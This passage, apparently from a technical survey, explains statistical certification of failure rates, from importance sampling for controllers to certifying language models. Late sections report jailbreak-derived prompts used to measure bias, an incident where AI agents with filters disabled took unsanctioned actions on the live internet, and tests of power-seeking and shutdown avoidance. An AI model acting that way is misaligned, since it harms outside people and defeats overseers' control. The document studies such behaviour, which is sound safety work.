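The harder question is what the certificate can rule out beyond the failures already found. Suppose the system also fails in a region that has probability $u$ under the target, and the search missed it. Only the target share of the mixture can reach this region, so each run lands there with probability $(1-\alpha)u$. The chance that all $n$ runs miss it is

$$\left(1 - (1-\alpha)u\right)^n.$$

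To bring this chance down to $\delta$, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)\,u}$$

runs. For a region with probability 0.0001 and an error level of 5%, plain sampling takes about 30,000 runs. The mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ takes about 60,000, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ about 300,000. The number of runs grows by the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is also the largest weight.

Any valid bound must allow for the region, because when every run misses it, the tester has the same data as for a system without it. The last term in the bound of Dietrich and colleagues makes this allowance, and is about two and a half times as large as the argument requires.

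Whether weighting helps therefore depends on what the tester needs to know. It is useful if a controller is known to fail about 1% of the time and the tester wants to estimate that rate more precisely. If the controller has no known failures and the tester wants to certify a failure probability of at most 0.01% at 99% confidence, plain sampling takes 46,050 runs, while a mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ needs at least 92,000. This second case is common because designers usually repair the failures a search finds and then want to know how often the controller still fails.

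### Underestimates that look precise

Many rare-event methods report an estimate and a standard error instead of a certificate, and both can be misleading if the sampling misses a region where the system fails. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a system with one state variable $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution when the system is in use. The system fails if $x$ is at least $\gamma$ or at most $-k\gamma$, where $k$ is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the failures at $x \geq \gamma$ and samples from a normal distribution centred at $\gamma$.

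With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$, the true failure probability is about 0.019%, and five sixths of it comes from the left side. But a draw from the shifted curve has a probability of only about $10^{-14}$ of landing among the left-hand failures. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is almost certainly close to 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of six, yet the reported standard error is only about 2% of the estimate.

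Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) stress in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this happens even though the estimator is unbiased. Its average over all possible samples is correct only because a left-hand failure would have a weight of at least five billion if one appeared. The tester would need around $10^{14}$ runs to see such a failure, so adding more runs doesn't help in practice.

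A defensive mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ would limit the weights to 2, but 10,000 runs would still have a 45% chance of missing the left side. The certificate would hold anyway, because its last term alone is about 0.25 percentage points, 13 times the true failure probability. The tester would have a valid bound but little idea of the actual value. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a rare-event estimate or a large-sample interval must be paired with a finite-sample bound before it can support a certificate.

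Arief and colleagues also tested two popular search methods on a problem with two failure regions:

- The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the most dangerous outcomes seen so far. With a single bell curve, it found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while usually reporting a relative error below 5%.
- *Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, estimates the chance of reaching each level of danger from the one before, then multiplies these chances. It underestimated by 30% to 40%.

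The cross-entropy method performed well with two bell curves, but a tester facing an unknown system would not know that two were needed.

### Replacing samples with an assumption

To prevent undetected underestimates, Arief and colleagues assume that if a state fails, every state at least as extreme in all variables also fails. They call this *orthogonal monotonicity*. In a braking test, for example, if the car crashes at some speed and brake wear, it would also have to crash at any higher speed with the same or greater wear.

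Under this assumption, each safe run rules out failures in a whole rectangle of states. If the car stops safely at 30 metres per second with 20% wear, it must also stop safely at every lower speed with less wear. Any failing state must lie outside all of these rectangles.

The uncleared area has a jagged edge, which makes efficient sampling difficult. The researchers therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and adjust its threshold until the predicted failure set contains the whole uncleared area. An optimisation program then finds the *dominating points*, the most likely states in different parts of that set. Sampling from bell curves centred on these points gives an estimate of the set's probability. This sampling needs no runs of the system, because it only checks whether each state belongs to the predicted failure set.

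The true failures are all inside the learned set, so the estimate is too high on average. With enough samples, the probability that the estimate falls below the true failure probability by more than a chosen fraction is at most $\delta$. This guarantee describes how the required sample size grows as failures become rarer but, unlike the bound of Dietrich and colleagues, does not give a margin to add to the result of a particular test.

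Arief and colleagues applied the method to a car following a human driver who changes acceleration at random every four seconds. They report that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds in total, were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. Plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

This saving depends on the assumption, since 1,000 plain runs could not exclude an arbitrary region of that size. The researchers describe the driving task as "close to" orthogonally monotone, so strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover it. A learned controller might handle an emergency stop but misjudge a moderate one, and after a safe run at the extreme, the method would wrongly treat the moderate case as safe. The method also needs a known target distribution, and its main theory assumes a bell curve. The researchers say it extends to mixtures of bell curves and other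 light-tailed distributions.

### Driving simulation since 2018

O'Kelly and colleagues applied rare-event sampling to a complete simulated driving system in 2018. They simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway, five of which imitated human drivers. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision and used the cross-entropy method to find conditions that made this time small. In the resulting distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

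That comparison leaves out the search. For the first controller, the search used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) before the 100,000 weighted runs. At the rarest danger level, the weighted estimate had a standard error of about nine per million, compared with 14 for 100,000 plain runs. But 600,000 plain runs, the same total, would have had a standard error of about five per million. The settings carried over to a second, camera-based controller, which needed only 20,000 search runs. At its three rarest danger levels, weighting reduced the standard error by more than using those 20,000 runs as extra plain runs would have. At the fourth and least rare level, the weighted estimate had a larger standard error than the plain one.

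The weighted estimates were also lower than the plain ones in seven of eight comparisons, by up to about 2.5 standard errors. We would expect this if the search had missed some failures, but it could also be chance, because the comparisons for each controller share the same runs.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduces a successor that moves gradually from normal conditions to dangerous ones through a chain of distributions. It estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions and multiplies the ratios. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that neighbours overlap more, which makes each ratio easier to estimate. The method assumes that the target distribution is known.

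Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used some of these techniques, such as subset simulation, but named the large number of variables in a driving scenario as a key limitation.

Recent work has concentrated on finding varied failures. Earlier searches tend to find only one type, so *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used to generate images, to produce many different failures.

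In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on a commercial truck's driving software. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. An older method, adaptive stress testing, caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, but they all followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more likely to occur under the assumed errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and the researchers attributed the other five to its planning software.

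The researchers did not reweight the results to match the assumed errors, so neither 95% nor nine in 300 is a failure probability under those errors. The 2,000 plain runs do certify, with 95% confidence, that the truck collides in at most 0.15% of runs under the assumed errors. A tester who wanted a tighter bound could build a defensive mixture from the failures found. If the mixture used only the stress-testing failures, the risky share of the runs would go to one pattern of collision, and only the target share could reveal the others.

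## What if the weights are unknown or the system behaves differently in use?

Estimated importance weights can support a valid certificate if the tester can bound their error. But no weighting can correct for a system that behaves differently in use, because the weights account only for how often each state occurs. The tester then needs outcomes from the system in use.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

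A tester may have thousands of recorded states from use but no formula for their density $q(s)$. One solution is to mix them with an equal number of test states and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Let $g(s)$ be the probability, according to the classifier, that state $s$ came from use. Near any state, the mixture contains target and test states in the ratio $q(s)$ to $d(s)$, so a perfect classifier would give

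$$g(s) = \frac{q(s)}{q(s) + d(s)}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad w(s) = \frac{g(s)}{1 - g(s)}.$$

If the groups differ in size, the tester multiplies this weight by the number of test states and divides by the number of target states. The classifier uses only the states themselves, so the tester doesn't need to know which states from use led to failures.

Small errors in $g$ matter most where the weights are large. In the vehicle example, test speeds are uniform and speeds in use have density $10x^9$. At a speed of 0.995, a perfect classifier outputs 0.905, which gives a weight of 9.56. An output of 0.93 would give a weight of 13.3, and an output of 0.88 would give 7.3. All of this vehicle's failures occur at speeds around 0.995.

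### Why Hoeffding's bound no longer holds as written

If the tester fits the classifier on separate data, the products $\hat w(s_i)Z_i$, where $\hat w$ is the estimated weight, are independent and Hoeffding's inequality still applies to them. But it now bounds the average of $\hat w Z$, which differs from the failure probability $p_Q$ unless the weights are right. If the tester fits the classifier on the states used in the bound, the products also depend on each other through the fitted weights.

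Suppose the classifier underestimates how different the two groups are, and the estimated weights are $6x^5$ instead of $10x^9$. The average of $\hat w Z$ is then 5.9% ($1 - 0.99^6$), but the vehicle fails 9.6% of the time. With 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 9.1 percentage points, so a typical bound is 15.0%, which happens to be true. With a million runs, a typical bound falls to 6.8%, and the bound is almost always false.

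The size of the error is easy to write down:

$$p_Q - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat w Z] = \mathbb{E}_D[(w - \hat w)Z] \le \mathbb{E}_D[\max(w - \hat w,\, 0)].$$

Adding the last quantity to the bound makes it valid again. The correction for clipped weights is a special case, with $\hat w = \min(w, c)$. In the example, the correction is 18.6 percentage points, so the bound after a million runs rises to 25.4%. Unlike a tester who clips known weights, a tester with estimated weights cannot calculate the correction, because it depends on the true weights.

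### Intervals for the weights

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaces the unknown weights with intervals that contain them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the same kind of guarantee as a certificate. The paper bounds how often a prediction set misses the right answer, but the method can also bound a failure probability.

It starts from *rejection sampling* with known weights, in which the tester keeps each run with probability $w(s)/w_{\max}$ and discards the rest. The density of the kept states is proportional to $d(s)w(s) = q(s)$, so the kept runs are independent draws from the target and the exact binomial bound applies. The tester keeps $n/w_{\max}$ runs on average.

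For the vehicle, 10,000 uniform runs leave about 1,000, of which about 96 are failures. The exact bound at 99% confidence is 12.0%, slightly tighter than the 12.6% from multiplying the unweighted exact bound by 10. As with other randomised rules, two testers with the same runs could publish different bounds.

If the tester knows only an interval for each weight, Park and colleagues take the worst case over all weights in the intervals. Kept failures raise the exact bound and kept successes lower it, so the worst case uses the upper end of the interval for every failed run and the lower end for every successful one. If every interval contains its true weight with joint probability at least $1-\delta_w$, the final bound holds with confidence at least $1 - \delta - \delta_w$.

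Suppose the tester knows every weight to within 20%. The limit on the weights rises from 10 to 12, and in the worst case the tester keeps about 96 failures and 603 successes. The exact bound is then 17.0% instead of 12.0%. Even an unlimited number of test runs would only lower it to 13.7%. To get below that, the tester would have to narrow the intervals on the weights.

In experiments with nine shifts in image data, the method of Park and colleagues met its error limit on all nine, while existing approaches did not. But the theory that guarantees its intervals for the weights assumes that the two densities are smooth, so that states close together have similar weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) treats an easier case, in which only the proportions of the classes change, so there are only finitely many weights to bound.

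### When errors in the weights matter

Errors in the weights do little harm if the chance of failure is similar in every state. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, build this into what they call a deployment certificate. For the failure probability of a finished controller, their argument gives

$$p_Q \le \mathbb{E}_D[\hat w Z] + \Delta_w \Delta_s + \Delta_{\mathrm{shift}},$$

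to which the tester adds a margin for the finite sample. Here $\Delta_w$ is the average absolute error in the weights, and $\Delta_s$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest chance of failure in any state. The last term, $\Delta_{\mathrm{shift}}$, limits how much the chance of failure in a given state can change between testing and use. The estimated weights must average 1 under $D$.

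The vehicle always fails at some speeds and never at others, so $\Delta_s$ is 0.5. With the weights $6x^5$, $\Delta_w$ is 0.372 and the product is again 18.6 percentage points. If the chance of failure ranged from 1% to 5% across speeds, the same weights would add only 0.7 points.

Lou and Luo acknowledge that nobody can fully evaluate this certificate in the field. The tester can learn something about $\Delta_s$ from the test data, but calculating $\Delta_w$ requires the true weights, and calculating $\Delta_{\mathrm{shift}}$ requires outcomes from the target.

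Their experiment with photographs of clothing shows how the weights can be wrong without obvious signs. The task was to choose prediction sets that miss the right answer at most 10% of the time, and to exceed that limit in at most 5% of trials. Images that were difficult for the model were more common in the target data than in the calibration data.

The method gives the calibration cases random weights, multiplies these by the estimated importance weights, and repeats this many times. It then picks a setting for which 95% of the repetitions show an acceptable error rate. Over 400 trials:

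| Weights | Trials that exceeded the 10% limit |
|---|---|
| Exact | 7.0% |
| Estimated from class probabilities and uncertainty measures | 6.5% |
| Estimated from class probabilities alone | 28.0% |

A method that ignored the shift failed in every trial. In the last row, the classifier had the wrong inputs for detecting the shift, so its weights were too flat. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual one, normally a sign that the weights are harmless. A low effective sample size can be a sign of trouble, but the classifier may also produce a high one by failing to detect the shift.

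In a test that predicted wealth from satellite images, where the shift came from natural differences between countries, the method exceeded its limit in 1.6% of trials. The two methods that ignored the shift did so in 26% and 29% of trials. These figures cover only the data splits that passed a check for enough overlap between the countries.

### Refusing to certify

A procedure can also return no bound when there is too little evidence. In one of Lou and Luo's simulations with only 10 calibration cases, 93% of trials produced no setting that their method could certify.

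*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when a refusal is unavoidable. Its system answers some questions and passes the others on. The system must answer at least a chosen share of all questions, and at most a chosen fraction of its answers may be wrong. Without the first requirement, a system could get a certificate by answering almost nothing.

They prove that if the tester knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure, however many samples it uses, can reliably certify every system that meets the requirements, even those that meet them by a margin. As a simpler example, suppose a system fails at 1% of states, scattered too finely for any sample to reveal a pattern, and the weights can be as large as 10. In use, states might occur as often as they did in testing, or the failing ones might be ten times as common. A record of states from use looks the same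 in both cases, because no recorded state exactly matches a tested one. A valid bound must therefore allow for a failure probability of 10%.

Certification becomes possible again if the tester can divide the states in advance into $K$ groups and assume that the weight is constant within each. The tester can then estimate each group's weight by dividing the group's share of the target states by its share of the test states. Liu and colleagues add an allowance for the error in these shares, and their procedure issues a certificate only if the resulting bound meets both requirements.

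They compared several methods in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each:

| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights with an allowance for error | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated weights treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst case over a range of weights | 0 | 0 |

In one setting, the method with exact weights certified every time with 16,384 samples, while the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The methods also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights doesn't account for all of this 64-fold increase. In a separate test with larger samples, none of the 16,297 certificates from estimated weights was false, although a certificate from a procedure that almost never certifies would normally deserve suspicion.

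The guarantee still depends on the groups. Suppose the vehicle's tester uses ten speed bands of equal width. The weight in the top band averages 6.5 but ranges from 3.9 to 10, and all the failures are at the upper end. Weighting each failure by 6.5 gives an estimate of 6.5% instead of 9.6%, however many speeds the tester records. Liu and colleagues constructed a similar case in which their certificates became false and nothing in the data the procedure uses revealed this.

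The procedure was also tested on two language models answering questions, calibrated on one collection (SQuAD) and applied to another based on news articles (NewsQA). To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure refused to certify the models in all 2,000 trials, 1,000 for each model. Checking the answers afterwards suggested that the refusals were right, since at a 10% error rate the weaker model could have answered only about 5% of the questions and the stronger one about 21%. Treating the estimated weights as exact would have certified the weaker model in 99.9% of trials, with 28% of its answers wrong.

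### The same state, a different outcome

Under a conditional shift, the weighted estimate is wrong even when the weights are exact. Suppose the vehicle's brakes wear down after testing, so that it fails at every speed above 0.95 instead of 0.99. If speeds in use have the same distribution as in testing, the failure probability rises from 9.6% to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40.1%, but the weighted estimate from the old runs is still 9.6%.

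To see why no other function of the state would help, write $f(s)$ for the chance of failure in testing and $f'(s)$ for the chance in use. Weighting the test runs by any function $h(s)$ gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_D[h(s)Z] = \int h(s)\,d(s)\,f(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{while} \qquad p_Q = \int q(s)\,f'(s)\,ds.$$

These agree state by state only if $h(s) = w(s)f'(s)/f(s)$, which nobody can calculate without knowing how the system behaves in use. The formula also fails for speeds between 0.95 and 0.99, because the vehicle never failed there in testing, so $f(s)$ is zero and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero.

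The tester can sometimes remove the problem by changing the definition of the state. If the tester measures brake wear and includes it in the state, states with worn brakes have just become more common, which is a covariate shift. Weighting can then correct for it, as long as some of the tests used worn brakes. This works only for causes that the tester has thought of and can measure. A system that detects a test and behaves differently also causes a conditional shift.

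### What reweighting recovered in a language task

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of shift on a program that sorts users' requests by purpose. The program acts only when its answer looks reliable enough, and a certificate from past data states that at least 90% of the answers it acts on are correct. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the program's categories, made up 6.25% of the evaluation data but 18.18% of the official test mixture, so a certificate from the first does not carry over to the second.

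In controlled experiments, the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30%. They then created a conditional shift by changing some of the program's confident, correct answers into errors while keeping the requests the same. The table shows the share of accepted answers that were correct and the share of requests on which the program still acted.

| Change | Repair | Correct answers | Requests acted on |
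|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not reported |
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | New outcomes from the target | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | New outcomes from the target | No certificate | 0% |

Exact weights brought accuracy back above 90%, but the program acted on fewer than half of the requests. Estimated weights recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but still missed the target. Under the conditional shift, the requests had not changed, so a classifier comparing old and new requests could not detect it. Refusing to certify at 10% was reasonable, because if a tenth of the confident answers are wrong, even the ones that look most reliable can hardly be 90% correct.

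Monitoring detected changes too slowly to substitute for a new certificate. Priye and colleagues checked the true outcome for 5% of requests and tested for a change at 40 points in time. Within 2,000 probes, their monitor detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. A shift of that size adds at most two or three errors to every hundred checked answers, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Until the monitor detects the shift, the program keeps acting on requests under a certificate that no longer holds.

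### Checking a fresh sample

The direct remedy is to draw a new random sample from the target, check what happens in each case, and compute the exact binomial bound. This bound doesn't depend on the weights, the earlier data, or the system behaving as it did before. A small sample can be enough if the limit is loose. At 90% confidence, 15 cases without a failure are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 15%, 22 are enough for 10%, and 45 are enough for 5%.

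*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* applies this to power grids, which must be able to lose any single line without overloading another. The operator skips the full calculation for outages that a fast approximation scores as harmless.

Each time the controller changes the grid's operating point, the method picks outages at random, regardless of their scores, and runs the full calculation on them. It then tests score limits from the strictest onward and stops at the first one that fails. It also runs the full calculation on every outage that scores above the last limit that passed. If the approximation is poor, the method skips fewer outages, which makes it slower but does not affect its guarantee.

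The aim was that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. On a model grid with 1,354 connection points, a score limit calibrated on past data missed this target when conditions changed, and 67.1% of the skipped outages would have overloaded a line. With fresh checks, only 1.1% of the outages skipped without checking would have done so, but the method had to run the full calculation for 47% of all outages.

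Another test replaced the operator's usual rule with a controller that minimised cost. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%. The old limit let through 16.6%. The method with fresh checks let through 4.3%, but it needed the full calculation for 84% of the outages, so it saved very little work.

The guarantee covers the whole skipped group, including the outages in the random sample. If a fifth of that group was sampled and all the dangerous outages were among the rest, up to 18.75% of the unchecked outages could be dangerous. The guarantee also depends on the full calculation being correct, and it covers only overloaded lines, not problems such as low voltage.

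Each sample certifies only the conditions it came from. An operator who wants 90% confidence that the next 1,000 certificates all hold has to divide the error level by 1,000. This raises the minimum sample for a 15% limit from 15 to 57 outages per certificate.

Dangerous outages in the power grid sample are only calculated, whereas each fresh case for a machine is a real run. In the 459 runs needed to certify a 1% failure probability at 99% confidence, a vehicle that fails 1% of the time would crash about 4.6 times on average. Using a test track would make this safer, but the certificate would then apply only to driving on that track.

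### Choosing between the three approaches

A tester who has neither exact weights nor fresh outcomes can bound the worst-case failure probability over all distributions within a chosen distance of the sampling distribution, as the total variation bound does. Park and colleagues cite work on prediction sets that allows for all shifts up to a limit on an *f-divergence*, one of a family of distance measures that includes total variation and relative entropy. If the relative entropy of the target with respect to the sampling distribution is at most $L$, the failure probability in use is at most the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, p_D) \le L$.

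For the vehicle, $L$ is 1.40. The table compares the three approaches at 99% confidence, assuming typical samples. The first two use 10,000 uniform test runs made before the brakes wore down. The second does not account for the chance that the intervals for the weights are wrong.

| Approach | What it assumes | Bound with the brakes as tested | Bound with worn brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | | 9.6% | 40.1% |
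| Worst case within a relative entropy of 1.40 | The limit on the distance is correct | 48% | 48% |
| Estimated weights, known to within 20% | The intervals are correct and behaviour is unchanged | 17.0% | 17.0% (false) |
| 1,000 fresh runs from the target | Conditions stay as they were during sampling | 12.0% | 43.8% |

The worst-case bound holds for the worn brakes only by luck, because the limit of 1.40 covers changes in speed but not in behaviour. A tester can set a limit that covers both by measuring the distance between joint distributions of states and outcomes. But without outcomes observed in use, the tester can't determine from the data how large that limit should be.

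Estimated weights make most sense when real runs are dangerous or expensive, states from use are easy to record, and there is good reason to think behaviour has not changed. They can also help a tester decide whether a controller is safe enough to try at all. A fresh sample is the better choice wherever checking the outcomes is practical, and it is the only one of the three options that can reveal a change in behaviour.

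## Can a sample of prompts certify a language model?

A sample of prompts can certify a language model for the distribution that produced the prompts, just as sampled starting states certify a controller. Here the state is a prompt, or a task for an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A run is the response to the prompt or everything the agent does on the task. The failure indicator is 1 if a human or automatic judge marks the result as a failure. The same bounds apply, but the distribution is harder to specify.

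Most tests use a benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester who runs the whole list knows the exact failure fraction for that list and needs no margin of error. A claim about prompts outside the list requires the list to be a random sample from a wider distribution, which a hand-picked list is not. The developer may also have trained the model on the list.

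### Certificates for bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use a program that draws prompts at random instead of a list. They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession. For each draw, the program puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts. A bias detector then compares the two responses, and the draw counts as a failure if it finds a disparity. They repeat this 50 times for each pair and compute exact binomial bounds at 95% confidence.

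One version draws the prefix as a random string of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Another starts from a known *jailbreak*, a text written to get around a model's safety training. It then mixes in instructions from other jailbreaks and changes a few tokens at random. A third adds noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, so the tester needs access to the model's internals.

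The table gives the share of unbiased results for 250 sentences about professions. The last column gives the lower and upper bounds, each averaged over the 250 certificates for jailbreak mixtures.

| Model | No prefix | Unmodified jailbreak | Certified range, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
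| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

The GPT-4 row shows why the distribution matters, though these models are now several generations old. Testing the 250 sentences with or without the original jailbreak suggested almost no bias, but random variations on the jailbreak produced a clearly lower range.

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the best that 50 draws can give. With no failures, the two-sided exact bound is 92.9% to 100%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 draws, so a certificate based on that many draws cannot distinguish it from a model that fails once in a million.

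Each certificate covers one pair of prompts, and on average up to 12 or 13 of the 250 could be false. If the draws for different sentences are independent, the researchers could also pool all 12,500 draws. Hoeffding's inequality applies even if the failure probability differs from sentence to sentence, and the one-sided margin for the average failure probability over the 250 sentences would be 1.1 percentage points.

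The failure indicator depends on the detector, which matched human judgment in 76% of cases. If the detector disagreed with people equally often on the certified draws, and every disagreement was a biased response it missed, a certified limit of 7.1% on detected bias would allow up to 31% actual bias. Refusals also count as unbiased, so several models, including Claude and Llama, got good results partly by declining to answer.

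Chaudhary and colleagues describe their certificates as statements about average behaviour, not behaviour under attack. The random-token version includes every possible jailbreak of the chosen length, but each has a negligible probability of being sampled. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of drawing a particular 20-token prefix is about $10^{-94}$.

### Certificates for knowledge

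The same approach can certify the probability of a correct answer. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) generate questions from a *knowledge graph*, a network of entities joined by named relations. Their program draws a small connected piece of the graph and turns it into a question whose answer is the entity at the end. One medical template asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. The prompt also contains a passage about each entity in the question. The program can shuffle these passages and add a distractor, a passage about a similar entity that does not answer the question, to imitate the clutter of real documents.

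They wrote nine distributions for a medical graph and 50 for a graph built from Wikipedia, with each of the 50 starting from a fixed entity. The exact binomial bounds showed that larger models answered more reliably and that distractors and shuffling lowered accuracy throughout. Model size had made no consistent difference for bias. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), presents the resulting model rankings as the first with formal guarantees.

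A ranking of this kind holds for questions drawn from the generator. A doctor's questions may involve other relations, vaguer wording or passages that contradict each other, and the certificate does not cover them without importance weights. Those weights depend on the density of the target distribution, which nobody can write down for free text.

The generator does provide a distribution that others can read and dispute. *Lumos* (2025) includes written specifications for such programs, among them a medical multiple-choice test with three randomly drawn wrong drugs and a test of whether a model reveals private information from a collection of company emails. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, extends the method to conversations with several turns. Each sample is then a whole conversation, for the same reason that a tester of controllers scores whole runs.

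### Ten agent runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on one of two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

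If the runs were independent, Hoeffding's inequality at an error level of 0.05 gives

$$\frac{10}{122} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 122}} \approx 0.082 + 0.111 = 0.193.$$

The failure probability was therefore at most about 19%, averaged over the seven models and two networks in the proportions AISI used, with the internet on and the filters off. The Chernoff bound gives 15.6%, and it also holds when the failure probability varies between runs, because a product of positive factors with a fixed average is largest when the factors are equal. The exact binomial bound would be 13.5%, but it assumes the same failure probability in every run.

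The published figures imply very different rates for different models. The exact bounds below assume one failure probability within each group.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Hoeffding, 95% | Exact binomial, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 39.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 23.5% | 12.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 18.5% | 6.6% |

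Reading 19% as a limit for Mythos 5 would put the limit below the 21% of its runs that failed.

The independence of the runs is also doubtful. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so one run could affect later ones. Nobody outside AISI can tell how many independent groups the 122 runs amounted to, but if there were 30 of roughly equal size, Hoeffding's bound would be about 31%.

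The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI suggests that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding checks that tasks are solvable, so its next tests will come from a different distribution. It declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and the 19% does not justify making such an estimate.

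### Failures too rare to sample

A failure rate that looks small in a test can produce many failures in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 0.3%, which allows three million failures in a billion queries. Certifying at most one expected failure per billion queries at the same confidence requires three billion prompts without a failure, and a judge has to check every response.

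Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each prompt. A model usually picks its output at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on another attempt. They call the probability that a prompt produces a harmful output its *elicitation probability*, $p_E$. They estimate it by sampling many outputs or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output. The estimate is informative even when no output in the test was harmful.

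They then study how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Each prompt gets a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_E),$$

which rises with $p_E$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, allows three kinds of tail. The researchers assume the one called Gumbel, for which

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

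when $n$ is large. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p_E$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. If the one-in-1,000 threshold were $3 \times 10^{-4}$ instead, the forecast would be 6.1%. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about one prompt above that threshold, so a single draw can change the forecast considerably.

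### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, requesting instructions to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Measure | Gumbel tail | Bell curve |
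|---|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. With 900 prompts and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

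They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every prompt once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because many small chances add up. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. It randomly varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a business gives a model. The average error in estimating the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

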